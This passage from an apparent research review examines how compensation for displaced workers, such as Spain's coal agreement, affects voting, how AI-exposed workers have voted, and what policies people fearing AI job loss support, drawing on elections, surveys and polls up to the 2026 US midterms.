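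On VoxEU, a site where economists summarise their research, they add that the funds also reduced turnout by 9 points. This makes the result harder to interpret, because the money may have made people content or less interested in voting. For example, if 75 of every 100 eligible people vote, 22 of them for populists, and then nine voters stay at home, four or five of them populist voters, the populist share of the vote falls by roughly 9 percent without anyone changing who they support.

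### Do cuts matter more than payments?

Rickard suggests that voters may react more strongly to cuts than to increases, as Pierson's theory predicts. The raw figures are consistent with this, but the British cuts were also much larger than the French funding. The best-funded French department received about €16 per resident over five years, while the British cuts took £447 a year from the average working-age adult.

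Rickard's stronger estimates imply that each extra euro per resident lowered the National Front's vote by 0.09 points. After adjusting for exchange rates and the share of residents of working age, that is four or five times as many votes per euro as the British cuts moved. A training scheme is unlikely to be that efficient, so the comparison mostly shows how imprecise the French estimate is. Because of that imprecision, these studies can't establish that voters dislike losing €100 more than they like gaining it, and none of them compared a cut and an increase of the same size among the same people.

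The evidence on duration is also lopsided, because researchers followed the cuts for longer.

| | People covered | How they could see it | Elections or years studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, benefit cuts | Claimants, mostly in poor districts | Smaller payments to the household | Support for UKIP stayed higher among affected people up to 2016 |
| Sweden, tax and benefit reforms | People without steady work | Working neighbours pulling ahead | Sweden Democrats' rise up to 2014 |
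| Italy, shared services | All residents of small municipalities | Everyday local services | 2013 and 2018 in mountain areas, only 2018 elsewhere |
| United States, trade aid | Certified workers | Mainly through their own support | 2004 |
| France, EU fund | Workers dismissed because of trade | Leaflets, press releases, newspapers | 2012 |
| Italy, EU regional funds | Whole municipalities | Local projects and spending | 2013 |
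| Spain, coal agreement | Miners and mining communities | Union meetings, regional newspapers | April 2019 |

### The Spanish coal agreement

Spain is different because the government closed the coal industry itself and still gained votes. When the Socialist party, PSOE, took office in June 2018, coal mining employed fewer than 1,700 people directly and depended on state aid, which EU rules would soon ban for uncompetitive mines. After six weeks of talks with unions, mining companies and provincial governments, the government agreed in October to close 28 mines by the end of 2019. It promised €250 million in support for the affected areas up to 2027.

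Miners who were over 48 or had 25 years' service could retire early. Younger miners received €10,000, plus 35 days' pay for each year worked, and access to retraining. industriAll Europe's *Just Transition Agreement* (2025), a trade union federation's summary, also lists a labour pool for the workers. Mining towns received money for new businesses and for cleaning up the land.

Bolet, Green and González-Eguino, in *How to Get Coal Country to Vote for Climate Policy*, compared 108 mining municipalities with 416 others in the same three provinces. In Spain's April 2019 general election, the Socialist vote share rose by 1.8 percentage points more in the mining municipalities, after moving in parallel in the two groups in earlier elections. By contrast, Rickard, citing her earlier research, notes that Spanish voters turned against the governing party where a plant had moved production abroad.

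Payments to individual miners don't seem to explain the gain, since it was no larger in municipalities with more miners. It was larger in Asturias, where about 31 percent of mining workers belonged to a union, compared with around 20 percent in León and Teruel. Unions held local meetings to explain the deal and publicly backed the Socialists before the vote. Negotiators also told the researchers that money for local industry had been essential to winning their support. The union result is tentative, however, because Asturias differs from the other two provinces in many ways.

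Payments to individuals can still limit backlash among recipients. Milan provides an example from outside the labour market. Italo Colantone and co-authors found that owners of older cars moved towards the Lega, a radical right party, after the city banned their vehicles, but owners who received compensation did not. A local agreement can also benefit neighbours who never qualify for a payment, such as the pensioners who moved to the right in regions exposed to imports.

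Timing may have helped too. Spanish voters knew the terms of the deal six months before the election, and the mines were not due to close until eight months after it. American and French workers had to lose their jobs first and then wait for officials to approve an application. Spain's 1.8 points therefore measure the response to a promise. The closures did happen, and the Elcano Royal Institute's *From phasing-out to phasing-in* reports that coal's share of Spanish electricity fell from 14.3 percent in 2018 to 2.8 percent in 2022. But the study ends in April 2019, so it can't show whether the Socialists kept the extra votes after the mines closed. Its main result also doesn't concern the radical right, so the deal may have won votes for the government without taking any from radical-right parties.

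### What an AI programme could copy

The best-supported lesson for governments is to avoid cutting general benefits and local services while AI is displacing workers. This could be difficult when displacement is straining the budget. Earlier funds for displaced workers had small effects, so a special fund for AI-displaced workers would probably do little to offset broad cuts.

Governments could also copy Spain's timing. A bank that plans to automate its back office usually knows months ahead, so there is time to agree on early retirement, severance and retraining before anyone is dismissed. Spain's budget was about €149,000 per displaced miner, including the money for towns. Spending the same amount per person on 100,000 clerks would cost nearly €15 billion.

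Bargaining over jobs lost to AI would be harder, however. Spanish mining unions had little reason to hold out for keeping the mines open, because the industry was dying. A bank or insurer that replaces clerks with AI may be highly profitable, so its staff could reasonably ask why they have to leave at all. Their union might then demand restrictions that protect jobs rather than ask for compensation.

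The local part of the Spanish deal works badly for scattered workers. If an insurer in Madrid dismisses 60 clerks, they may live in 40 different neighbourhoods, none of which has lost its main employer, so there is no obvious town to invest in. Politicians also have less reason to act, because a thousand angry voters are less likely to make a party lose a seat if they are spread across the country than if they live in one constituency.

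Existing funds have a similar gap. *Towards a European Transition Support Fund* (2018), from the Jacques Delors Institute, proposed extending the EU's globalisation fund to job losses from robots and digital technology, and the EU widened the rules to cover automation in 2021. But Bruegel's *The European Globalisation Adjustment Fund* shows that the fund's 147 cases between 2007 and 2016 all involved large firms or regional clusters of small ones. The current rules normally require at least 200 dismissals within a few months, so the 60 clerks in Madrid would get nothing from it.

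One Swedish program supports displaced workers by occupation instead of place. Since the 1970s, employers and white-collar unions have jointly run a job security council, which employers fund through a small payroll charge. It gives dismissed office workers advice and job-search help wherever they live. The Sweden Democrats grew while the council was operating, so it does not guarantee against backlash, but it could reach a payroll clerk whom a regional fund would miss. It would do much less for a graduate whom no firm has hired, because she has no employer paying into it.

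## How workers exposed to AI have voted so far

Workers exposed to robots moved towards the radical right, but workers exposed to AI have not clearly done the same. In Western Europe, people in occupations exposed to AI lean towards the mainstream right. In the United States, AI hiring helped the Democrats in 2024, according to one study, although its vote data look faulty. Part of the difference from robots is probably that many workers exposed to AI still expect it to raise their pay. All this evidence comes from years when firms were adopting AI but few people had lost jobs to it, so it cannot show whether mass displacement would cause a backlash later.

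### Who counts as exposed

The best-known measure comes from Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans, who published it in 2021. They took ten things AI can do, such as recognising images or translating text, and asked people how closely each one related to 52 human abilities, from written comprehension to trunk strength. They then combined the answers with official American ratings of how much each occupation relies on each ability:

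exposure of an occupation = sum over abilities of (AI relatedness × weight in the job) ÷ sum of the weights

Suppose there were only two abilities: written comprehension, with an AI relatedness of 0.8, and trunk strength, with 0.1. A payroll clerk whose job is 90% comprehension and 10% strength would have an exposure score of 0.73. A roofer whose job is 20% comprehension and 80% strength would score 0.24.

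Felten's team rescaled its AI exposure scores so that the average occupation scores about zero. *From Aspiration to Disillusion?* (Inglese 2025) lists personnel clerks at 1.35 and lawyers at 1.33, against −1.51 for machine operators and −1.75 for roofers. Exposure to AI therefore rises with education, whereas exposure to robots fell as education rose. Graduates were already less likely to vote for the radical right, so a simple comparison would show AI-exposed workers voting for those parties less often even if AI had changed nobody's vote.

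A high exposure score can mean that AI will replace a worker or make her more productive. Economists at the International Monetary Fund later adjusted the scores for complementarity, the likelihood that AI will assist a worker instead of replacing her. Judges and payroll clerks both have exposed jobs, but AI is more likely to assist judges because most people will want a human to give the verdict.

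Newer measures use records of how people actually use AI. *The political geography of AI exposure* (Muro, Jones and Methkupally, 2026) uses Anthropic's data on the use of its Claude model. It gives uses in which the model completes a task with little human input twice the weight of uses in which a person works alongside it, then averages the scores across each American county's mix of jobs.

Of the 100 most exposed counties, 62 voted Democratic in 2024. Muro and his co-authors warn that this reflects where office workers live and doesn't show that AI changed any votes. Similarly, Nicholas Bloom and Christos Makridis found in *The Politics of AI* (2026) that 30 percent of Democrats and 25 percent of Republicans used AI frequently at work in early 2026, but the gap was no longer statistically significant after accounting for education.

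AI exposure scores vary little between states, from 10 or 11 percent in the least exposed, such as Nevada and Mississippi, to between 13 and 17 percent in the most exposed, such as Massachusetts. The best evidence on trade and robots came from comparing regions, but that method relies on differences between them, and AI exposure varies much less from place to place than factory jobs did.

### Exposed workers in Western Europe

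Lall (2026) notes in *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* that many people fear AI will destroy jobs, yet workers in highly exposed occupations tend to expect it to improve their pay and job prospects. People who expect to earn more have less reason to want the government to redistribute income. They should also be less inclined to support parties that promise redistribution, which in Western Europe increasingly include the populist right as well as the left.

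Lall studied how exposure to AI relates to political preferences, using observational data on occupations and an original experiment. People in occupations more exposed to AI were less supportive of redistribution, the left and the populist right, and more supportive of the mainstream right. Exposure to robots, by contrast, raised support most for the radical right and somewhat for the radical left.

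The observational evidence cannot easily separate the effect of AI from other differences between workers such as lawyers and roofers. Lawyers voted for mainstream right-wing parties long before chatbots existed. Experiments help because researchers randomly assign the information people receive, so education can't explain a difference between the groups. But these experiments record opinions shortly afterwards, and those opinions may not last until an election.

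Knotz's *The Political Effects of the AI Revolution* (2025) supports the idea that expected gains from AI affect political views. In European Social Survey data, it found that people with the most to gain, whose jobs combined high exposure to AI with high complementarity, were less supportive of redistribution and of right-wing populists.

Other evidence fits Lall's account less well. In Britain, 24 percent of workers expect to lose from AI and 10 percent expect to gain, and the two groups support redistribution about equally. In *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia 2024), a random group of British adults used generative AI. Using it made them more positive about the technology and no more worried about their jobs. Their support for progressive social policy rose, when on Lall's account it should have fallen.

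The way AI exposure is measured may also affect the results. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) finds that current models differ widely in their forecasts of which occupations are vulnerable. *How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?*, which linked AI exposure to more radical right support, scored occupations by how far AI patents overlap with their tasks. This method may give more weight to industrial uses of AI than a score based on human abilities does. The study's interviews also ended before the release of ChatGPT, so it describes the politics of people in certain jobs, not their reaction to generative AI.

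### American counties that advertised AI jobs

Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025), in *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, studied US presidential voting in 2020 and 2024. They searched millions of online job advertisements for skills such as machine learning and measured each county's AI shock like this:

AI shock = sum over occupations of (rise in the AI share of the county's advertisements × the occupation's share of county jobs in 2009)

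In a hypothetical county, 2 percent of jobs in 2009 were in software and 5 percent in accounting. The AI share of job advertisements then rises by 4 percentage points for software and by 1 point for accounting. The county's shock is 0.02 × 4 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.13 points, slightly more than the study's standard deviation of about 0.1.

In a comparison of 2,715 counties with others in the same congressional district, controlling for Chinese imports, robots, Covid-19 and union strength, an AI shock one standard deviation larger raised the Democratic vote share by 3.4 percentage points. The gain was about 5 points where Republicans had previously won more than 70 percent of the vote, and about 2 points in Democratic strongholds.

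Antoniades and his co-authors give two reasons. In Republican areas, they argue, moderate voters rewarded the party in the White House for a strong local economy. Surveys partly support this: moderates in places with larger shocks reported less unemployment and approved more of President Biden. In Democratic areas, they argue, new jobs attracted graduates, who tend to vote Democratic. The Cooperative Election Study, an academic survey that followed about 6,000 people from 2020 to 2024, only partly supports this explanation. Participants who moved to places with more AI hiring were more likely to have a degree, but no more likely to call themselves liberal or Democrats.

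The main result also has problems. It links a tiny change, one extra AI advertisement per thousand, to 3.4 points of the vote, almost five times the effect Colantone and Stanig found for the gap in exposure to Chinese imports. AI advertisements were probably more common in places that were booming for several reasons. Most trade studies guard against this by using national or foreign trends, but this study uses the county's own growth in AI hiring, so a county that was already prospering could have advertised more AI jobs and also voted more for the incumbent.

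A test on 2016 to 2020, before generative AI spread, should have shown no effect. It showed none on the Democratic vote share but a significant one on which party carried the county.

The vote data look wrong. The paper's summary statistics show the Democratic share rising by an average of 5 points between 2020 and 2024, but the party's national share fell by about 3 points. Most counties moved towards Donald Trump, and Kamala Harris won no county that Biden had lost. The 3.4-point estimate deserves little weight until someone repeats the analysis with corrected data.

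Even a sound version of the measure would mostly capture workers who benefit from AI. Its list of skills includes TensorFlow, a tool for building AI models, and Kubernetes, which engineers use to run software on many computers. Employers who advertise for these skills are hiring specialists, and a payroll clerk in the same county could lose her job without affecting the measure.

### When expected gains turn into losses

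Both studies suggest that people who expect to gain from AI have little reason to vote against it. In an earlier version of Lall's paper, *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the only condition for this was that expected wage gains exceed expected losses. The 2026 version adds that incomes must rise without a matching rise in the risk of losing work. That added condition could quickly stop being met.

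Suppose a worker expects a raise of g if she keeps her job, and benefits would replace a share r of her current pay if she lost it. Her expected income falls below what she earns now once the risk of losing her job passes

tipping point = g ÷ (g + 1 − r)

With the replacement rates estimated earlier for a payroll clerk, the tipping points are:

| Expected raise | Florida (25%) | Denmark (55%) | Germany (60%) |
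|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 4% | 5% |
| 5% | 6% | 10% | 11% |
| 10% | 12% | 18% | 20% |

An American clerk who expects a 5 percent raise from AI stands to lose on average once the risk of losing the job reaches about 6 percent, while a German or Danish clerk can tolerate almost twice that risk. If expected gains keep exposed workers calm, that calm should end sooner in liberal welfare states. The real thresholds are probably lower everywhere, because most people dislike risk, benefits run out and a job provides status as well as pay.

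Lall's argument and Antoniades and colleagues' economic explanation predict different reactions after that point. On Lall's account, exposed workers would want more redistribution, which in Western Europe would help both the left and the populist right. If people instead vote on the state of the local economy, they would punish whoever is in government. The American study can't show whether voters rewarded the incumbent party or the left gained for other reasons, because the Democrats held the White House when AI hiring took off. The president is now a Republican, so the 2028 election should be a better test. Voters in counties where AI is creating jobs would favour the Republicans if they reward incumbents, while an influx of graduates would still help the Democrats.

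People who expect AI to harm jobs in their industry already tend to be more discontented with politics. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. About a quarter of workers valued their job mainly for the money, and the rest mainly for its purpose, company or status. Those who worked for money were the most negative about AI's political effects to begin with. But the other groups showed a steeper rise in pessimism about politics, and in the belief that the system is "rigged", when they expected AI to damage jobs in their industry.

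In a survey, one in five workers said they would not give up their job even for a guaranteed income of 120 percent of their salary. This supports the theory that benefits can't fully make up for lost work, but the survey measured attitudes only once, and people who are pessimistic in general may also expect the worst of AI.

### Votes after hiring falls and layoffs

Inglese's study comes closest to testing how people vote after AI has hurt their prospects. He used the British Election Study, which questioned the same people repeatedly over 29 rounds between 2017 and 2024. For each of 18 fields of study, he estimated which occupations graduates usually enter, how exposed those occupations are to AI and how the number of vacancies in them changed. He then compared people from more and less exposed fields before and after ChatGPT's release.

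On two of the three measures of exposure, people from more exposed fields became more favourable to redistribution by 0.02 to 0.03 points on a five-point scale, equivalent to two or three people in every hundred moving up one step. Support for Labour rose by about one percentage point on one measure and didn't clearly change on the others. Support for Reform UK, the main radical right party, did not change on any of them, and the margins of error rule out a rise of more than about half a percentage point.

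The study found no effect on support for the radical right, although its data stop in 2024. Labour gained slightly, but it was in opposition for most of the period, so the gain could have been a vote against the government. The results also fit the converse of Lall's argument, since people whose prospects worsened wanted slightly more redistribution. Inglese leaves open whether disappointed graduates will eventually turn to the radical right.

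Studies of ordinary layoffs offer a rough guide to how people might vote if AI caused mass layoffs. *From Pink Slips to Polling Stations* (Hernandez Martinez, Krolikowski and McCallum, 2026) matched about 85,000 of the notices that larger American employers must file before mass layoffs to elections from 1996 to 2024. The typical case affected 206 workers, about 1 percent of a county's labour force. In the elections that followed, the Democrats' margin over the Republicans rose by 0.5 percentage points, measured as a share of the voting-age citizen population. Republicans lost more votes than Democrats gained, so turnout fell slightly.

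Surveys suggest that the mix of people who voted changed, and that few voters changed sides. There was no clear evidence that voters punished incumbents. The results were similar for layoffs outside manufacturing, which is relevant because AI mostly threatens office work.

In Sweden, by contrast, Dehdari (2022) found that layoff notices shifted votes to the right. Sweden has more generous benefits than the United States, yet the reaction there favoured the right more, which the compensation hypothesis does not predict. Sweden's proportional elections gave discontented voters a separate radical right party to choose, whereas Americans unhappy with the Republicans could mostly only vote for the Democrats or stay at home.

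Linking workers' votes to their employers will probably give better evidence on AI itself, since two firms with identical jobs may use AI very differently. In Switzerland, Kurer and Allardice are combining firms' job advertisements with a household survey that records how people vote. This could show whether workers vote differently when their own employer adopts AI.

### The 2026 midterms

The US midterm elections of November 2026 gave voters their first chance to react after three years of declining entry-level hiring. The Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that AI came last among the issues behind people's votes, at 1 percent (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Yet opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests on the same day. Chow (2026) argues in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres also helped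 the Democrats win control of Congress. AI decided so few votes that it could have changed the result only in very close races.

The ballot results fully count as backlash, since people voted to stop data centres. They are weak evidence of a reaction to job loss, because data centres also affect their neighbours through electricity demand and land use, and the workers most exposed to AI live mainly in large cities. A ballot measure also lets people oppose a data centre without abandoning their party. Most European countries rarely hold binding local votes of this kind, so similar anger there would have to show up in protests or in support for parties.

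## What people who fear losing work to AI want from government

AI has been the deciding issue in few votes so far, so surveys are the main guide to what threatened workers would demand. Workers who expect AI to take their job are clearly more likely than others to support a tax on robots, and slightly more likely to support a basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. They are less keen on retraining. Generous welfare states seem to weaken their demand for more benefits but not their support for taxing robots. These surveys measure opinions rather than backlash, and nearly all respondents still have a job.

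### Who expects AI to take their job

The best source is Risks that Matter, an OECD survey of people's economic worries. The latest round, in November and December 2024, surveyed more than 27,000 people in 27 countries. Workers rated how likely it was that an AI tool such as ChatGPT would take over their job within five years. Chueri (2026), in *AI, the Future of Work, and the Politics of the Welfare State*, counted everyone who answered "likely" or "very likely" as fearing replacement. About 35 percent of workers did, with hardly any difference between education levels. The share was above 50 percent in Turkey and South Korea and about 20 percent in Austria and Estonia.

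The question measures what people expect, and some of their answers may reflect general insecurity about work. In *More Effective Social Protection for Stronger Economic Growth*, the OECD's report on the survey, Thomas writes that about a third of workers also expected to lose their job to someone working through an internet platform, and 28 percent expected it to move abroad. Yet 57 percent thought technology would help their job fit better with their private life. People were more pessimistic about their country than about themselves, with 68 percent of all respondents expecting AI to raise unemployment.

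The OECD asked only people in paid work, or temporarily away from it, the question about their own job. Chueri's comparison therefore leaves out graduates who can't find a first job, the group with the clearest losses so far.

White-collar workers may have become more worried since 2024. In Jacobs's mid-2026 survey, 40 percent of white-collar workers thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace them within ten years, compared with 29 percent of manual and service workers. His Indian respondents, who were mostly office workers and unusually worried about automation, probably widened that gap.

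### Robot taxes, benefits and training

Chueri compared the two groups' support for four policies, holding constant their education, income, age, sex and job security.

| Policy | Workers who expect AI to take their job | Other workers |
|---|---|---|
| Robot tax | about 60% | about 47% |
| Basic income | about 55% | about 50% |
| Higher unemployment benefits | nearly half | slightly fewer |
| Adult training | about 53% | more than 60% |

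The gap in support between threatened workers and others is widest for the robot tax. Training is the only one of the four policies that threatened workers support less than others do, and this holds across age groups and education levels. Chueri argues that retraining pays off too slowly to appeal to people who expect to need money soon. People who feel safe may like it as a way of helping others.

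The robot tax also has an unusual mix of supporters. Richer people were less likely to support basic income and higher unemployment benefits, but support for robot taxes did not vary clearly with income or education. Respondents who thought that many people receive benefits they don't deserve were more likely than others to support robot taxes and training, and less likely to support unemployment benefits and basic income.

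Some proposals for a robot tax would use it to slow automation, while others would spend the revenue on people who lose their jobs. Chueri classes the tax as a way of preserving work, but a respondent might support it because she wants employers to pay for her compensation.

More fear would not change national opinion much either. The rates in the table imply that about 50 percent of all workers would support a robot tax if a fifth expected AI to take their job, as in Austria, and about 54 percent would if half did, as in South Korea. Training would remain more popular either way, because most of its support comes from people who don't expect to need it. A sharp rise in fear might matter more by making existing supporters care enough to base their vote on the issue, but these questions didn't measure how much people care.

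### Generous countries and the demand for limits

To test whether the welfare state affects these preferences, Chueri added each country's public social spending, as a share of national income, to her model. In simplified form:

support = a + b × fear + c × spending + d × fear × spending

Fear is 1 for workers who expect AI to take their job and 0 for everyone else. The last term lets the effect of fear vary with a country's social spending. Suppose b is 12 points and d is −0.4 (both figures are invented). In a country that spends 15 percent of its national income on social programmes, fear raises support for higher unemployment benefits by 12 − 0.4 × 15 = 6 points. In a country that spends 30 percent, fear has no effect on that support.

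Chueri found that where governments already spent more, threatened workers were less likely to want them to expand unemployment benefits or basic income. The pattern was weaker for training. Spending made no clear difference to support for robot taxes, which threatened workers strongly supported everywhere.

Threatened workers in countries with generous welfare states seem to feel less need for additional benefits but are just as willing as those elsewhere to tax robots, whereas the compensation hypothesis implies they should be less willing. If that pattern holds, calls for compensation will be louder in the United States than in Denmark or Germany, while calls for restrictions that protect jobs will be about equally common among threatened workers in all three. Restrictions would then make up a larger share of what threatened Danes and Germans demand.

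Different starting points may explain part of this contrast. Belgians asked about raising unemployment benefits already have high ones, whereas no country has a full robot tax. But no country has a nationwide basic income either, and support for one still fell as spending rose.

Total spending is also a crude measure of regime type, as Esping-Andersen argued. France spends a larger share of its national income than Denmark but insures an unemployed clerk in her thirties for six months less. The countries that spend least, such as Mexico, Turkey and South Korea, are also among those where people worry most about technology, and they fit none of the three main types. Chueri's result may reflect differences between South Korea and Austria more than differences between the United States and Denmark. Spending also doesn't show how strict a country's dismissal laws are, so the test can't show whether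 protected insiders want restrictions more than other workers do. With only 27 countries, the test could easily miss a modest effect of spending on support for robot taxes.

### Why earlier surveys pointed to benefits

Before ChatGPT, researchers found that workers who feared automation mainly wanted better unemployment benefits. For *Automation Risk, Social Policy Preferences, and Political Participation* (2022), Kurer and Häusermann surveyed about 12,500 people in late 2018, in two countries from each of four types of welfare state: Denmark and Sweden, Germany and the Netherlands, Britain and Ireland, and Italy and Spain. Workers estimated the chance that a robot, software or AI would automate their job within ten years, and the median answer was 10 percent.

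People who rated their risk of losing work higher were more likely to support raising unemployment benefits. They were no more likely to want spending on education or on services that help the long-term unemployed back into work. Kurer and Häusermann had thought graduates who felt at risk might prefer retraining, but those graduates wanted higher benefits at least as much as less educated workers did.

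Busemeyer and Tober (2023), in *Dealing with Technological Change*, used the 2020 round of the OECD survey, with 24,676 respondents in 24 countries. They added a question that asked respondents to divide a fixed budget of 100 between five ways of helping with technological change.

| Use of the budget | Average share |
|---|---|
| Education and vocational training for young people | 22 |
| Basic income | 22 |
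| Retraining for people of working age | 21 |
| More generous benefits and services | 18 |
| Subsidies to the hardest-hit firms | 17 |

People who felt most threatened by technology gave about three more points to benefits than those who felt least threatened, and about three fewer to education and training. The shift is modest, but it matches the preference for immediate help that Kurer and Häusermann found.

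Chueri, by contrast, found that fear of AI barely raised support for unemployment benefits. Much of the difference comes from the options each survey offered. Busemeyer and Tober listed only ways of spending money, so respondents who wanted to slow technology down couldn't choose that. Busemeyer and Tober acknowledge this and cite Spanish research in which affected workers wanted rules that would slow the pace of change. Threatened workers may have wanted both spending and such rules all along. AI may also have changed opinions, but no earlier survey of this kind asked the same people about robot taxes, so Chueri can't tell whether fear of AI has increased support for them.

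A second disagreement is over generosity. Busemeyer and Tober measured the share of a low-paid worker's former income that unemployment benefits replace after a year, which is closer to what a dismissed clerk would notice than total spending is. Where that share was higher, people gave benefits a smaller part of the budget. But the difference came mainly from people who felt secure, while those who felt most threatened put benefits ahead of training whatever their country offered. Gingrich and Wu likewise found that national differences in support for policy often come from people less exposed to technology.

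Chueri, by contrast, found that higher spending reduced the demand for benefits among threatened workers. Both findings can be right, because approving of a policy is different from ranking it first. A threatened Danish worker might think unemployment benefits are already high enough, yet still prefer them to a training course when they have to divide a fixed budget.

All three studies suggest that promising training is unlikely to win the support of people who expect to lose their job. They don't show that training fails to help those people find work.

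### How much money would replace a job?

Jacobs surveyed people in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India to test whether cash could make up for losing work. Google DeepMind, the AI company where he works alongside his post at Oxford, supported the survey.

Workers considered a hypothetical offer to give up their job in return for a guaranteed income, while keeping benefits such as their pension and health care. The income started at 60 percent of their current salary and rose 10 percentage points at a time until they accepted or it reached 120 percent. A slight majority had accepted by 80 percent, and about three-quarters by 100 percent.

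The overall refusal rate of one in five is partly due to India, where 29 percent turned down even 120 percent. In the three rich countries, 16 to 18 percent refused. The Indian respondents were an online sample of mostly urban graduates.

Danes and Americans value their work for quite different reasons, but similar shares would refuse to give it up.

| What workers value most in their job | Denmark | United States |
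|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits | 19% | 38% |
| Purpose and learning | 30% | 34% |
| Company and belonging | 28% | 18% |
| Status and recognition | 22% | 11% |
| *Would refuse 120% of salary* | *17.9%* | *17.9%* |

Jacobs's data give little reason to expect that cash compensation would satisfy American workers much better than Danish workers, or the reverse. Americans are twice as likely as Danes to work mainly for money, and across the four countries refusal was least common among people who work for pay (14 percent), followed by those who work for company or status (17 percent each) and those who work for purpose (23 percent). But slightly more Americans also work for purpose, which partly offsets the difference. Applying these rates to each country's mix of workers gives a refusal rate of about 18 percent for both.

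The results are mildly encouraging for compensation. Most workers would stop working if they kept their full salary, including many who say that pay isn't what they value most. But no government offers close to a full salary. With the benefits estimated earlier for a payroll clerk, losing income would be a bigger problem for most people than losing purpose. Jacobs concludes that a basic income may be necessary but not enough.

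People who thought AI was likely to replace them said they would accept less money to give up their jobs, by 2 to 4 percentage points of salary for each standard deviation of perceived threat. They may have expected to lose the job anyway, or they may have liked it less. Jacobs also warns that nobody actually gave up a job, and that people may exaggerate their attachment when they lose nothing by refusing. The answers are also limited as a basis for forecasts because dismissed workers can't refuse. Someone who would never agree to give up her job might still adjust quietly after losing it, and someone who would gladly give it up for 80 percent of her salary might be furious to lose it for 25 percent.

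### Americans want workers protected and AI controlled

Polls of the general public in the United States in 2026 show broad support for restraining AI development. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll of 2,140 adults in late September, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans, and 8 percent thought it too slow. The share varies somewhat with who is asked and how. Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026) describes another September poll in which half of voters said AI was moving too fast. In a third, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

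About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. If both figures are 80 percent, at least 60 percent of adults must want both, so most Americans don't seem to choose between safety regulation and job protection. Accelerating AI has less support. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story on the same poll, reports that about half gave promoting innovation that level of importance, and slightly fewer did so for competing with China.

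Respondents rated each goal separately, so the poll can't show which goal they would put first when a policy, such as a robot tax, serves only one.

*Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes a poll of more than 7,300 adults. People who thought AI would speed up economic growth outnumbered those who disagreed by 10 points, but people who doubted it would create more jobs outnumbered those who thought it would by 30 points. These views would suit a campaign for redistribution, because together they imply that AI will bring gains that workers won't receive.

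Neither major US party has a clear lead yet in public trust on AI. An AP-NORC poll found that 23 percent of adults trusted the Democrats more, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. Either party's proposals could therefore still change what voters ask for.

Comparable polls from other countries are older. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) reports on a survey in 11 countries in spring 2024. In every country, a majority wanted an independent authority to regulate generative AI, from around 60 percent in Italy and South Korea to more than 80 percent in Britain. South Koreans were among the most likely to expect AI to take their own job but among the least likely to want a regulator, so a country's fear of job loss seems to be a poor predictor of its support for regulation.

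### Priority, cost and the experience of losing a job

Most Americans want more regulation of AI, but few vote mainly on that issue. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 66 percent support for more regulation in October, up six points since December 2025, with majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans in favour. A growing share also wanted the president and Congress to make AI a priority, though it ranked behind inflation and the economy. A month later, only 1 percent of midterm voters named AI as the main issue behind their vote. More campaigning might not change that, since Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* that politicising AI reduces its potential to mobilise people.

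Most of these questions also leave out the policies' downsides. Chueri's respondents could support a robot tax without hearing that it might raise prices, hold down wages or send investment abroad. Busemeyer and Tober's fixed budget is more realistic, and under it even the most threatened people moved only a few points out of 100. A survey that asked whether people would accept a downside, such as a smaller pay rise, in return for slower automation would give a better idea of how many would still support an actual law.

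Fear may also lead people to withdraw from politics. Kurer and Häusermann found that workers who expected automation to take their job were slightly less likely to have voted in the last election, mainly among the less educated. AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a ‘job killer’ negatively influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026), a press release about a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, also reports that people who see AI as a replacement for workers are less politically engaged. If this pattern is typical, the people with the most reason to want a robot tax may be among the least likely to press for one.

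Hardly any of these surveys reached people who had already lost work to AI. In an August poll that Berkowitz cites, more than a quarter of young American adults said they had lost a job to AI or knew someone who had, but the poll didn't separate the two groups. The closest evidence comes from an ordinary recession. Yotam Margalit followed the same Americans from 2007 to 2011 and found that losing a job made people considerably more supportive of welfare spending, with the largest change among Republicans. Most of the effect disappeared once they found work again. Workers displaced by AI might therefore want compensation more than Chueri's respondents did while they are unemployed.

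## Experiments on blame and on rules for workplace AI

In polls, workers who expect AI to take their job support a robot tax more than other workers do, but polls can't establish that the fear caused the support. Experiments can test causes more directly. So far they suggest that hearing about machines taking jobs does little on its own to turn people against foreigners, while people quickly come to want trade barriers when they hear that work has moved abroad. Most people want AI rules to favour safety over innovation, and they want the strictest workplace rules when AI eliminates jobs without making firms more profitable.

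### How a survey experiment isolates a cause

In a typical survey experiment, researchers write several versions of a news story that differ in one detail and randomly assign each person one to read. The groups then have roughly the same mix of ages, incomes and political views, so a difference in their answers to a question comes from either the detail or chance. Differences due to chance tend to shrink as the groups grow.

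Suppose 1,000 people read that a firm replaced its staff with robots, and another 1,000 read that it moved the work abroad. Afterwards 16 percent of the first group and 22 percent of the second want higher tariffs (the figures are invented). The estimated effect of the stated cause is 6 points, with a margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.16 × 0.84 ÷ 1,000 + 0.22 × 0.78 ÷ 1,000) = 0.034, or 3.4 points

The true effect therefore probably lies between 2.6 and 9.4 points.

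The estimate also depends on what the comparison group reads. It combines the effects of job loss and its cause if that group's story contains no layoffs, but captures only the effect of the cause if the story describes layoffs without explaining them. Researchers have used both designs, which explains some results that seem to conflict.

### One factory closure, six causes

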